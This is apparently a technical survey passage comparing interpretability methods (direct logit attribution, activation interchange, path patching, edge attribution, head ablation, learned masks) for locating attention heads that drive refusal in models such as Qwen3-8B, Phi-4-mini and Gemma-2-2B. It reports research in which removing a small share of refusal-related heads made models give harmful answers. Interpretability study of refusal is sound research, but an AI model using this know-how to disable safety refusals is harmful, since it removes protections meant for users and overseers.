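*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) provides good evidence that a contrast of this kind matters. It used a close relative of DLA to find heads that retrieve facts from long texts, comparing what each head contributed from the passage containing the fact with what it contributed from the rest of the text. Some heads contributed heavily to the right answer, but mostly from the rest of the text, and neutralising them hardly affected retrieval.

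### The screen of Qwen3-8B

Frank scored all 1,152 attention heads of Qwen3-8B on 24 political pairs and ranked them by the absolute value of each head's average difference over the pairs. L35.H25 ranked first. It is in the last of the model's 36 layers, so only one MLP block and the final normalisation come between its output and the logits. The gate head L17.H17 ranked 149th, and 292nd on the larger set of 120 pairs.

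Each amplifier that Frank tested contributes less than 1% of the attribution at the output, and so does the gate. The highest-ranked heads are carriers. Frank identified the gate and the amplifiers by intervening on heads, not by their DLA scores.

Gates do not always have low direct scores, however. On the sensitive prompts, without subtracting the controls, the gate L17.H17 in Qwen3-8B scores −0.041, slightly against refusal, while the amplifier L22.H7 scores +0.168. In Phi-4-mini, the gate L13.H7 scores +0.74, about half as much as the top amplifier, L16.H13, at +1.45. DLA would therefore have been much more likely to find the gate in Phi-4-mini.

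The top of the Qwen ranking also depends on which prompts are in the sample. Frank resampled the pairs 2,000 times with replacement and compared each new top ten with the original. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.66. Two top tens that share eight heads have roughly this overlap.

The scores also depend on the choice of tokens. In the worked example, a different answer token might change the direction to $(1,1,0.5)$. The same two writes would then score 0.4 and 0.2, and the difference between them would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

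To see how much this affects real rankings, Frank compared four related definitions of the direction on the 120 pairs. As long as the answer token came from the control prompt, the rankings of all heads correlated at 0.994 or more and the top five stayed the same. With "The" as the answer token for every pair, the ranking still correlated with the others at 0.982 or more, but its top five shared only two heads with theirs (an overlap of 0.25). The correlation can stay high when the top five change because it covers 1,152 heads and mostly reflects those in the middle of the ranking.

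L17.H17 ranked between 277th and 314th under all four definitions, so its low rank does not come from one particular choice of token. The comparison isn't an exact rerun of the original screen, because it used the most likely next token after the control prompt and averaged absolute differences instead of signed ones. A head that scores +1 on half the pairs and −1 on the other half gets 0 in the original screen and 1 in the later comparison.

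### Projecting onto a learned direction

A direction made from output tokens suits heads that directly affect the logits of particular tokens. A head in the middle of the model may write something that later layers still have to turn into words, so a direction learned from activations may be more informative for it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues used the projection $w_h\cdot\hat r$, which they called direct feature attribution, to pick the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B Chat that wrote most strongly toward refusal on harmful instructions.

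A more recent version is the refusal alignment coefficient in *From Detection to Refusal*, by Chu, Sun and Weng. The researchers let a model answer 51 pairs of harmful and neutral prompts and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. The difference between harmful and neutral answers gives a direction $d_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. The coefficient of a head in that layer is

$$c_h=\mathbb{E}\left[\bar w_h(y_{\text{harmful}})\cdot d_\ell\right]$$

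where $\bar w_h(y_{\text{harmful}})$ is the head's write averaged over the tokens of the answer to a harmful prompt.

Frank's score is measured just before the answer begins, while this coefficient covers the whole answer, so the two methods could select different heads even in the same model. A head that promotes "I'm sorry" once and then contributes nothing could rank near the top under DLA but get a low coefficient. The opposite could happen with a head that supports the later explanation of why the request is dangerous.

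The selections may still overlap. Chu, Sun and Weng took the heads they had selected from the answers and measured what those heads wrote at the last prompt token, which is the position Frank uses. The heads' mean contribution toward refusal was higher on harmful prompts than on neutral ones in all three models they tested this way:

| Model | Harmful prompts | Neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.235 | 0.148 |
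| Guanaco 7B | 0.425 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.976 | 0.259 |

These are averages over a group, so they don't show whether any particular head would rank high by both methods. A control is useful because, in Llama 2, the average signal on neutral prompts was 63% of that on harmful ones. The refusal alignment coefficient includes this baseline because it uses only the answers to harmful prompts, whereas Frank's difference largely removes it.

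The coefficient also favours layers where harmful and neutral answers lie far apart. Because $d_\ell$ keeps its original length, the same write gets a higher coefficient in those layers. The researchers computed $d_\ell$ from a stream that already contains the head's own write, so a head that behaves very differently in refusals helps define the direction used to score it.

The selection was fairly stable. The researchers repeated it on five random samples, each with 80% of the pairs, and compared the top 3% of heads. The average Jaccard overlap ranged from 0.79 in Guanaco to 0.97 in Llama 3. These values are higher than Frank's 0.66, but the test was easier because any two samples of 80% share at least 60% of the pairs, and the lists were about three times as long as Frank's top ten.

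A classifier can supply the direction too. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They trained a logistic regression to predict refusal from the last layer's activations at the final token, then fed it the write of one head at a time:

$$s_h=W^\top w_h+b$$

Here $W$ holds the classifier's weights and $b$ is its constant term. The four scores differ as follows:

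| Score | Direction | Position of the write | Subtracts a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA (Frank) | Refusal tokens minus answer token | Last prompt token | Yes |
| Direct feature attribution (Arditi and colleagues) | Difference of means | Last prompt token | No |
| Refusal alignment coefficient (*From Detection to Refusal*) | Difference of means, one per layer | Average over the answer | No |
| Classifier score (Yin and colleagues) | Weights of a refusal classifier | Tokens that close the reasoning | No |

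The choice of score affects which layers the important heads seem to be in. Frank's screen ranks deep heads highest. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* projects each head's write onto a refusal direction at the point where the model settles its response, and the ten strongest writers are all in layers 11 to 16. This measurement can only find heads that come before that point. The signal was also spread across many heads. The strongest, L16.H23, accounted for 11.7% of the total over all heads, the top ten accounted for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%.

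*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads whose OV circuits contribute to a direction shared by refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. The highest-scoring heads were in the last fifth of the layers in its Llama and Qwen models, but were spread from 12% to 60% of the way through its Gemma model. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) selected refusal heads by where they attend instead of what they write, and the most influential ones were mostly in the lower layers. Studies may therefore disagree about where refusal heads are as much because they score heads differently as because they use different models.

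A head's rank can change a lot with the scoring method. When Frank projected the heads' writes onto a learned sensitive-minus-control direction and ranked only the heads up to layer 17, L17.H17 came second. It ranks so low under DLA at least partly because DLA compares it with much later heads, along a direction made of output tokens.

### Heads with negative scores

Some heads get negative scores, and Frank calls their effect "counter-routing". A head whose output pushes away from refusal is a counter-refusal head. Because Frank ranks heads by the absolute value of their scores, a counter-refusal head can appear near the top of the list alongside the carriers, and the sign of the score distinguishes them.

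A head can favour refusal on both prompts and still have a negative difference. For example, a head that scores +0.2 on the sensitive prompt and +0.5 on the control has a difference of −0.3. DLA also gives a negative score to a head that raises the logit of the answer token, even if the head doesn't change the logits of the refusal tokens.

Yin and colleagues found the clearest case of heads working against refusal. They applied their classifier at every token of reasoning models' chains of thought. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the closing template tokens, which they call the refusal cliff. When they scored the heads at that point, a small number in the deeper layers had strongly negative scores, and they named these refusal suppression heads.

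To check that the heads had this effect, the researchers removed the ones with the most negative scores. Removing 10% of heads more than doubled the classifier's refusal score, and removing 3% brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. The second result is more convincing because the researchers had used the classifier to select the heads. They also warn that models can compensate for a missing head, so a removal experiment may misjudge what the head normally does.

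In their scoring, a head that writes nothing scores $b$, so the neutral point is $b$ rather than 0. Their classifier may also have partly learned to recognise harmful subjects, because the refusals it was trained on came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the ordinary answers came from UltraChat, a collection of everyday conversations. A head with a negative score could therefore be reducing the model's representation of harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found to be distinct from refusal.

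Other studies report only a few components that write strongly against refusal. Among the ten largest head contributions in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, only L15.H15's was negative, at −0.130 compared with +0.742 for the leading head. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) projected the average difference in each component's write between harmful and harmless prompts onto a refusal direction. In all four of its models, attention layers or heads made the largest individual contributions. The MLP blocks in layers 12 and 14 of Qwen3-4B wrote against refusal, but the study reports that pruning them would worsen its main behavioural score by about 0.1. The sign of a component's contribution therefore doesn't show whether the mechanism works better without it.

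Small negative contributions are far more common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) broke down ordinary next-token predictions in 18 models into contributions from single MLP units and single attention-head channels. Contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net result, so a net logit contribution of 1 would consist of about +8 for the token and −7 against it. Oskin attributes most of this opposition to the model managing its residual stream, not to a rival mechanism.

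Cancellation on this scale makes a figure such as "less than 1%" hard to interpret unless one knows what the total is. With +8 in favour and −7 against, a component that adds 0.1 supplies 10% of the net result of 1, but only 0.7% of the 15 obtained by ignoring signs. Whole heads would show less cancellation than single channels, because some of it happens within a head, but the choice of total would still matter.

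### Why a high score does not prove amplification

With the scale fixed, DLA accurately measures how much each write adds to the logits, but it doesn't show whether the write depends on a gate. Subtracting the control doesn't reveal this either, because a head that detects sensitive words by itself and a head that relies on the gate may both write toward refusal only on the sensitive prompt.

DLA also leaves out a head's effects through later components, so for the first of several heads in series, the score measures only what that head writes itself. A head scores 0 if its write is perpendicular to the direction $d$, even if later heads read that write. This fits L17.H17, which has little direct effect even though removing it changes what later heads contribute.

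Early and middle heads are at a further disadvantage because what they write changes on the way to the output. Oskin tested this in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Oskin also compared what components in the middle of the model write with what later components read. The correlation was −0.02 when the writes were expressed in output tokens and the reads in the reader's own layer, but +0.28 when both were expressed in the reader's layer. A direction made of output tokens can therefore hide a working connection between two heads.

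*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) compared several scores with the exact effect of replacing each head's output with its average. The comparison used a model with 1,600 heads and a task unrelated to refusal. The DLA scores were uncorrelated with the exact effects, while a gradient-based estimate that included the indirect paths that DLA omits correlated with them at 0.84.

In Gema and colleagues' study of retrieval, which included Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten heads with the highest direct scores were also among the ten that causal tests ranked highest. Yet when the researchers neutralised the top 50 heads together, the model's score on the retrieval task fell from 0.401 to zero. This suggests that the top of the list in Frank's screen is more reliable as a set of candidates than as a ranking of individual heads.

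*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found an even sharper contrast when it studied whether a model can report that researchers have inserted a concept into its activations. It examined features, which are units of a simplified copy trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Removing the 200 features that most strongly promoted the answer "Yes" did not measurably change how often the model detected the insertion. Removing fewer than 200 features that the study calls gates, which had negative DLA scores, cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. A search for high positive scores would have missed these gates for much the same reason that it misses L17.H17, although the gates are not attention heads and are unrelated to refusal.

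### Writes that later heads erase

The objection that DLA can give credit to a write that never has any effect goes back to Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They studied GELU-4L, a small transformer with four layers, and followed the write of one head in the first layer, L0H2. To see how much of this write $b$ was still present in a later stream $a$, they used the projection ratio:

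$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 when L0H2's output is fully present along that direction and 0 when none of it remains. It stayed near 1 until the attention heads in layer 2 added their outputs, then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed about 91% of its output.

The researchers then checked whether the erasing heads were responding to L0H2's output or would have written the same thing anyway. They subtracted that output from the input to the heads' value computation and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading L0H2's output.

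DLA counts the original write and its removal as two separate contributions to the logits. Across 30 text samples, the scores of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution, so L0H2's score alone greatly overstated its influence.

Janiak and colleagues constructed four prompts on which L0H2 had a high score for the right answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". They then replaced the input to L0H2 with unrelated text 300 times. The head's score for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed, so the head could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. When they did the same to other heads with high scores, those scores changed a lot.

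Frank's method avoids the simplest form of this problem. A head that writes the same thing on every prompt has nearly the same score on the sensitive and control prompts, so the difference is close to 0. The method does not help when a later head erases a write that depends on content. Suppose an early head adds 1 unit toward refusal only on the sensitive prompt, and a later head reads this and removes 0.9. The early head would look like a strong carrier and the later one like a strong counter-refusal head, although together they add only 0.1.

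This possibility is relevant to a pattern Frank reports. Among a set of selected heads, one group led by the gate contributes toward refusal and another contributes against it. Across prompts, the contributions of the two groups' leading heads have a correlation of −0.86. The second group might suppress refusal independently, or it might partly erase what the first group wrote. Either would produce a strong negative correlation. To distinguish them, one could remove the gate's write from the input to the opposing heads, as Janiak and colleagues did with L0H2, and see whether the opposition disappears.

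## Locating the heads with activation interchange and path patching

Direct logit attribution measures what each head writes without changing the model. To learn whether a head influences refusal, researchers have to change its activation and measure the effect. They have run such experiments on refusal since at least 2023, when Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso patched the activations of individual heads in Llama-2-7B-chat between harmful and harmless instructions. Frank either pushes a head's activation along a chosen direction or swaps it between the two prompts of a matched pair.

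### The score that both tests share

For each pair $i$, with sensitive prompt $s_i$ and control prompt $c_i$, both tests use the opening $y_i$ of the model's answer to the control prompt. Frank keeps this text fixed and measures how unlikely it is after a prompt $p$:

$$\ell_i(p)=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\frac{1}{P(\text{token }t\text{ of }y_i\mid p\text{ and the earlier tokens of }y_i)}$$

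Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in $y_i$. The result is the average negative log-likelihood per token, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The model generates nothing while Frank scores it, because the fixed answer is fed in token by token. The baseline gap is the difference between the two prompts:

$$G_i=\ell_i(s_i)-\ell_i(c_i)$$

Refusal is only one of several things that can widen this gap. In the pair about Tiananmen Square and the Berlin Wall, the fixed answer is about the Berlin Wall, so even a model that never refuses would be unlikely to give it in reply to the Tiananmen question. Frank's figures for Qwen3-8B imply an average gap of about 4.9 nats per token, so a typical token of the answer is more than 100 times as likely after the control prompt as after the sensitive one. Open refusal can explain little of this gap, since the model refused outright on only 9 of the 120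 sensitive prompts. Most of the gap probably comes from the change of subject. A head that moves the score may therefore be transmitting information about the topic rather than pushing the model toward refusal.

### Pushing a head along a direction

The directional intervention starts from a direction $v$ in the residual stream along which sensitive prompts differ from controls. A head's internal activation $z$ is much shorter than the stream and passes through the head's slice of the output matrix, $W_{O,h}$, before it joins the stream. Frank therefore looks for the direction inside the head whose output comes closest to $v$, scales it to length one, and pushes the activation along it at every token position:

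$$q_h=\text{normalize}\left(\arg\min_q \lVert W_{O,h}\,q-v\rVert^2\right),\qquad z'=z-\alpha\,(z\cdot q_h)\,q_h$$

The effect of the push is the drop in the score of the fixed answer on the sensitive prompt:

$$B_{ih}=\ell_i(s_i)-\ell_i(s_i;\,z\to z')$$

A positive value means that the push made the control answer more likely.

With $\alpha=1$, the intervention would remove the component along $q_h$. Frank uses $\alpha=5$, which multiplies that component by −4. This makes weak effects easier to see, but their size no longer matches the head's contribution in an ordinary run. Scaling $q_h$ to length one also discards information about how well the head can write along $v$.

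On the 24 political pairs Frank used for discovery, L22.H7 had the largest effect of any head in Qwen3-8B and closed 8.8% of the baseline gap. L17.H17 came sixth with 1.8%. The ranking was more stable than the one from direct logit attribution. When Frank resampled the pairs, the average Jaccard overlap with the original top ten was 0.92, compared with 0.66 for attribution. But this stability doesn't establish that the score measures the intended effect. If the score mostly reflects the change of subject, resampling the same kind of pairs will reproduce that every time.

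### Swapping a head's activation between two prompts

Activation interchange, the swap by which Frank defines gates and amplifiers, needs no direction. Writing $h\leftarrow c_i$ for "head $h$ takes its activation from the control run", the two measurements are

$$N_{ih}=\ell_i(s_i)-\ell_i(s_i;\,h\leftarrow c_i),\qquad S_{ih}=\ell_i(c_i;\,h\leftarrow s_i)-\ell_i(c_i)$$

$N$ is the head's necessity and $S$ is its sufficiency. Frank averages each over the pairs, then divides by the average gap to get a percentage.

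Suppose the fixed answer scores 3.5 nats on the sensitive prompt and 1.5 on the control, a gap of 2.0. Replacing the head's activation in the sensitive run with its activation from the control run lowers the score to 3.44, so necessity is 0.06 nats, or 3% of the gap. The reverse replacement raises the control run's score only to 1.502, so sufficiency is 0.002 nats, or 0.1% of the gap. This head fits the amplifier pattern. If the control run's score had instead risen to 1.54, sufficiency would be 0.04 nats, or 2% of the gap, and the head would be a candidate gate.

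Frank gives no cutoff for "little" sufficiency, and low sufficiency doesn't follow from the idea of an amplifier. In the earlier example of three heads in series, the last head reads 3.92 units of refusal signal and writes 1.57. Moving that output into a run with no refusal signal adds 1.57 units to the final total, and removing it from the sensitive run subtracts 1.57, so the head would be equally sufficient and necessary. The moved activation already contains the amplified signal, so the head doesn't need the gate in the new run.

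In a purely linear model, this equality would hold for every head, so any difference between necessity and sufficiency must come from a nonlinear step. That step may be part of the model, such as a later component that responds only when several signals are present together, or it may be the score itself.

Suppose the log-odds of the control answer are 4 in the control run and −1 in the sensitive run, and a head's write raises them by 0.1 in either run. The negative log-likelihood then changes by 0.072 nats in the sensitive run, or 5.6% of the gap between the runs. In the control run it changes by only 0.002 nats, or 0.15% of the gap, because the answer is already nearly certain. The head looks like an amplifier even though it has the same effect on the log-odds in both runs. This could easily happen in Frank's test, where the fixed answer is the model's own preferred reply to the control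 prompt. Clear sufficiency is therefore stronger evidence that a head is a gate than a lack of sufficiency is that it is an amplifier.

### Results in the three main models

On 120 pairs, the tests gave these results:

| Model | Strongest head in directional test | Effect (nats per token) | Strongest head in interchange | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L22.H7 | 0.137 | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% |
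| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 1.422 | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 1.015 | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% |

The two tests rank different heads first only in Qwen. In Phi and Gemma, the same head ranks first on both, so the directional test alone would have been enough to find the gate. The gates also differ in how well they fit the definition. In Phi-4-mini, sufficiency is almost as large as necessity, while in Gemma it is about a sixth as large, which is closer to the amplifier pattern.

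The effect in Qwen is small in absolute terms. Necessity of 1.13% is about 0.055 nats, so the swap makes each token of the control answer roughly 6% more likely. To check that this wasn't noise, Frank multiplied average necessity by average sufficiency, counting negative averages as zero, and then repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random signs. In each round, Frank randomly flipped or kept the signs of both values together for every pair. None of the rounds reached the observed product, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001, the smallest that 10,000 rounds allow. The result was the same when Frank compared L17.H17 with the best of the ten tested heads in each round, which corrects for having chosen the head with the highest score.

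The main limitation is that Frank interchanged only ten of the 1,152 heads, the ones ranked highest by the directional test on the discovery pairs. A head that starts the process by writing along some other direction would not have been tested. The sign-flip test shows that L17.H17 has a consistent effect, but an untested head could have a stronger one.

Activation interchange also can't show that the effect concerns refusal rather than the prompt's topic. The head's attention pattern helps somewhat. If L17.H17 simply carried the topic, it should attend to "Berlin Wall" as readily as to "Tiananmen Square", but on control prompts it attends to punctuation. A stricter test would add pairs of prompts on two harmless topics. A head that carries topics would have about the same necessity and sufficiency on those pairs as on the original ones, whereas a head specific to sensitive content would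 have almost none.

### Following one route with path patching

Interchanging the gate measures its whole effect on the answer, through every later component at once. Interchanging L22.H7 measures everything that head passes on, whichever earlier component it came from. Neither isolates the link that the words "gate" and "amplifier" imply, in which the gate changes what L22.H7 writes and this change alters the answer. Path patching does isolate it. For this link, the procedure would be:

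1. Run the model on the sensitive prompt and on its control, and store every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the sensitive prompt again with the gate's output taken from the control run. Hold all other heads before L22.H7 at their stored sensitive values, so that the change cannot travel through them.
3. Record what L22.H7 would now write.
4. Run the sensitive prompt once more with the gate back to normal, and replace only L22.H7's output with the recorded one. Compute everything after it afresh.
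5. Score the result and compare it with the unmodified sensitive run.

With $g$ for the gate and $a$ for the later head, the effect of the route is

$$P_{g\to a}=\ell(s)-\ell(s;\,a\leftarrow\tilde a)$$

where $\tilde a$ is the output recorded in step 3.

A small example shows how the three measurements differ. Suppose the stream holds 3 units of refusal signal on the sensitive prompt, 2 from the gate and 1 from elsewhere. Two heads in the same later layer read this signal. Head A adds 0.4 units per unit of signal and head B adds 0.2, so the total is $3+1.2+0.6=4.8$. On the control prompt, the stream holds no refusal signal.

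| Change to the sensitive run | Final signal | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | |
| Gate takes its control output | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Head A takes its control output | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Only the route from gate to head A changes | 4.0 | 0.8 |

A quarter of the gate's total effect of 3.2, or 0.8, runs through head A, and two thirds of the 1.2 units that head A writes depend on the gate. Interchange alone gives neither fraction. Knocking out the gate and measuring what head A writes would also give 0.8 in this example, since nothing lies between the two heads. In Qwen3-8B, four full layers lie between L17.H17 and L22.H7, so a knockout would include any effects that reach L22.H7 through those layers. Measuring only what L22.H7 writes also doesn't show how much that write changes the answer.

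Frank did not run path patching, so the claim that the gate acts directly on particular amplifiers remains untested. Knockout can address whether the gate influences them, directly or indirectly.

### Where path patching comes from

Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to explain how GPT-2 small identifies who receives something in a sentence. After a text that first names Mary and John together and then breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". The researchers worked backwards from the logits and first found a few late heads that copy the right name. By patching the routes into those heads, they found four earlier heads that steer the late heads' attention away from "John". They continued back to the heads that detect that "John" occurs twice. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language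 Models* (2023) followed the same steps in the larger GPT-2 medium and recovered the same circuit.

Wang and colleagues patched a head's queries, keys or values separately instead of its whole output. They patched the queries of the name-copying heads, and found that the values mattered most in the heads that steer them. The same method would settle whether the gate in Qwen changes what L22.H7 copies or where it attends, which the attention patterns leave open.

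Their circuit may also contain an early example of amplifier heads. Three heads acted on the keys of the steering heads, and the researchers hypothesized that they amplify a signal about position that other heads had already written. The researchers did not measure any gain.

Wang and colleagues held the other heads fixed but let the MLP blocks recompute, so their "direct" route from one head to another includes detours through MLP blocks. This matters a lot for refusal because Cheng and colleagues found that MLP blocks in Qwen3-8B carried much of an added refusal vector, so the detours could make up most of a route in that model. Running the procedure twice, once with the intervening MLP blocks free to recompute and once with them frozen, would separate the direct contribution from the contribution through MLP blocks.

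Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single routes to any set of them. A researcher names the routes that are supposed to matter, feeds the computation along all other routes with a different input, and checks how far the output moves. If $\delta$ measures the difference between two outputs, the share explained is

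$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(\text{original},\ \text{other routes changed})\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\delta(\text{original},\ \text{all routes changed})\right]}$$

The researchers tried this on induction, the best-understood case of two heads working in sequence. One head copies information about the previous token into each position, and a later head uses that information to continue a repeated phrase. In a model with only two attention layers, the standard account of this mechanism explained 28.2% of what the later heads contributed. The figure rose to 73.5% after the researchers added several more routes. A simple gate-to-amplifier account of a model with 36 layers could well leave out as much.

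Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that a high share shows only that the named routes are enough to explain the result. If each of ten heads pushes the output one way or the other and the majority determines the result, any six that agree will explain it perfectly, and the other four will look irrelevant.

### Estimating every route at once with gradients

Path patching takes several model runs per pair of prompts for each route. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, which makes about 645,000 routes from a head to another head in a later layer, before counting MLP blocks or separating queries, keys and values. Edge attribution avoids most of these runs. It estimates a route's effect by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with the later component's input.

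Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy introduced a version with a single gradient in 2023. Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov added integrated gradients the following year, which means averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between the two prompts. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ with input $x_v$, the estimate is

$$\hat N_{u\to v}=\left(u(s)-u(c)\right)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e_k},\qquad e_k=e(c)+\frac{k}{m}\left(e(s)-e(c)\right)$$

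Here $e(s)$ and $e(c)$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, which must have the same length. Scoring every edge in the model takes two ordinary runs and $m$ gradient computations.

Averaging the gradient over several points helps most where a component has saturated. Suppose the gate raises the attention score of one position relative to another from −5 on the control prompt to +5 on the sensitive one. The share of attention on that position rises by 0.987, from 0.007 to 0.993. The curve is almost flat at the sensitive end, with a slope of 0.0066, so the estimated change from a single gradient there is only 0.066. Averaging over five points gives 0.98.

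An estimate from a single gradient can also have the wrong sign. If a later component responds to a signal $x$ as $x(3-x)$, the slope at $x=1$ is 1, so the estimate for a move from 1 to 3 is an increase of 2, but the response falls by 2. Averaging the gradient between 1 and 3 corrects the error in this case because only one quantity changes.

When integrated gradients score a head in a real model, everything else changes along with that head, which causes a problem for finding amplifiers in particular. Suppose the refusal signal is the product of two heads' writes, each 0 on the control prompt and 1 on the sensitive one. Removing either write from the sensitive run lowers the signal from 1 to 0, while adding either to the control run leaves it at 0, so each head has necessity 1 and sufficiency 0. Integrated gradients give each head about 0.5, because the other head's write averages about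 0.5 along the path from the control run to the sensitive one. A head that adds 0.5 on its own gets the same score, though its necessity and sufficiency are both 0.5. The score therefore combines necessity and sufficiency, which Frank's definitions separate.

If one component's influence reverses depending on what another is doing, averaging over blended inputs, which correspond to no real text, can still give an edge a score whose sign differs from its effect in either actual run. When researchers average over many pairs, the scores of edges that help on some pairs and hurt on others also move toward zero. Edge attribution therefore works well for narrowing down a long list of edges, and path patching can then test the highest-ranked ones.

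### Removing one head at a time

A simpler way to rank heads is to remove each one and see how much the output changes, with no control prompt at all. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, built a score of this kind, which they call Ships. For a harmful query $q$ and a head $h$, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's next-token distribution with and without the head:

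$$\text{Ships}(q,h)=D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(q)\,\Vert\,p(q;\,h\text{ removed})\right)$$

The score uses only the next-token distribution, so the model doesn't have to generate a full answer for each removal. Zhou and colleagues report that their method takes 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate full answers. For sets of queries, they use a related score that compares the main directions of the last layer's activations before and after removal.

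The divergence is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a head that supports refusal from a counter-refusal head. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from the usual distribution suggests a move toward complying. But the score would also rise if removing a head shifted the first word from "I" to "Sorry" or made an existing refusal more certain.

Results also depend on how a head is removed. Zhou and colleagues used two methods, one that spreads the head's attention evenly over all earlier positions and one that shrinks its output to almost nothing. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the ten highest-scoring heads under the two methods hardly overlapped. The researchers conclude that the heads they found with even attention extract information that the model needs to recognise harmful requests. But spreading a head's attention evenly may also make it output an unusual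 mixture of information that disrupts later layers. Some of the head's score would then come from this disruption and not from the loss of its normal function.

Removing an important head can also make it look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Interchange can hide a head's importance in the same way, since the rest of the model recomputes after the swap.

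Interchange does avoid giving credit to heads that do general work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had GPT-2 small continue phrases like "The organization estimates that 50-", which it normally completes with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they fed one head a version of the prompt's number blurred with random noise, but only to 88.0% when they fed it a different, ordinary number. The head seems to detect that there is a number, regardless of which one. Similarly, a head that detects that the user has asked a question could score highly on Ships but would have almost no necessity in a pair where both prompts are questions.

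### Choosing many heads together

All the tests so far rate heads one at a time, which works badly when one head can substitute for another. If either of two heads is enough to produce a refusal, changing only one has no effect, and both appear irrelevant. Frank's data suggest that groups matter, since ten heads that write toward refusal, from five layers, together had 3.31 times the necessity of the gate alone.

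Learned masks search for groups directly. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, attach a multiplier between 0 and 1 to every head's output. These multipliers have nothing to do with gate heads. Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts only the multipliers $G_h$, so as to minimise

$$\mathcal L(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;\,G)-\lambda\sum_h\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

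The first term rewards good predictions of the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that the first term stays dominant. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the multipliers toward 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them toward 0. Nam and colleagues fit the mask once with each sign. A head helps the task if its multiplier stays high when $\lambda$ is negative, and interferes with the task if its multiplier stays low when $\lambda$ is positive. If the multiplier moves toward 1 in one fit and toward 0 in the other, the head doesn't matter for the task.

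Their tasks were syntax, common sense and mathematics, not refusal, but the results bear on how far any list of heads can be trusted. They repeated each fit with ten random seeds. In the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B, 72.8% of heads helped with the syntax task in at least one fit, but only 0.7% did so in all ten. The model evidently contains many overlapping groups of heads that can each perform the task, and which group the search finds depends partly on chance. A head's role then depends on which other heads are active, so "amplifier" may describe what a head does within one such group rather than a fixed property of the head.

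Masks and patching still agree to some extent. Heads identified by earlier patching methods had clearly higher helpfulness scores than the rest when Nam and colleagues took each head's best score across all fits. They describe patching as missing more heads than masks do but falsely identifying fewer.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) use masks to choose which heads to interchange. They add a concept vector to the activations at one of ten token positions, or at none, and the model has to report the position or answer "none". Each mask selects exactly 32 middle-layer heads, whose outputs the researchers swap between runs with and without the vector. Swapping the heads selected by one mask makes the model report a position when no vector was added, which resembles a test of sufficiency. The researchers train a second mask separately to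 find heads whose swap stops the model from reporting a vector that was added, which resembles a test of necessity. They call both sets gate heads, though the sets may contain different heads, whereas Frank requires a single head to pass both tests.

By patching heads one at a time, Zou and colleagues found a second group, one or two "router heads" in a later layer that help determine which position the model names. They then patched both groups in the same run, taking the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with it at another. Qwen3-4B named the router heads' position in 38.0% of trials and the gate heads' position in 2.9%. The same design could test whether a refusal amplifier's output still has its effect when the gate is off, by setting the gate (L17.H17) to its control output and the amplifier (L22.H7) to its sensitive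 output in a single run.

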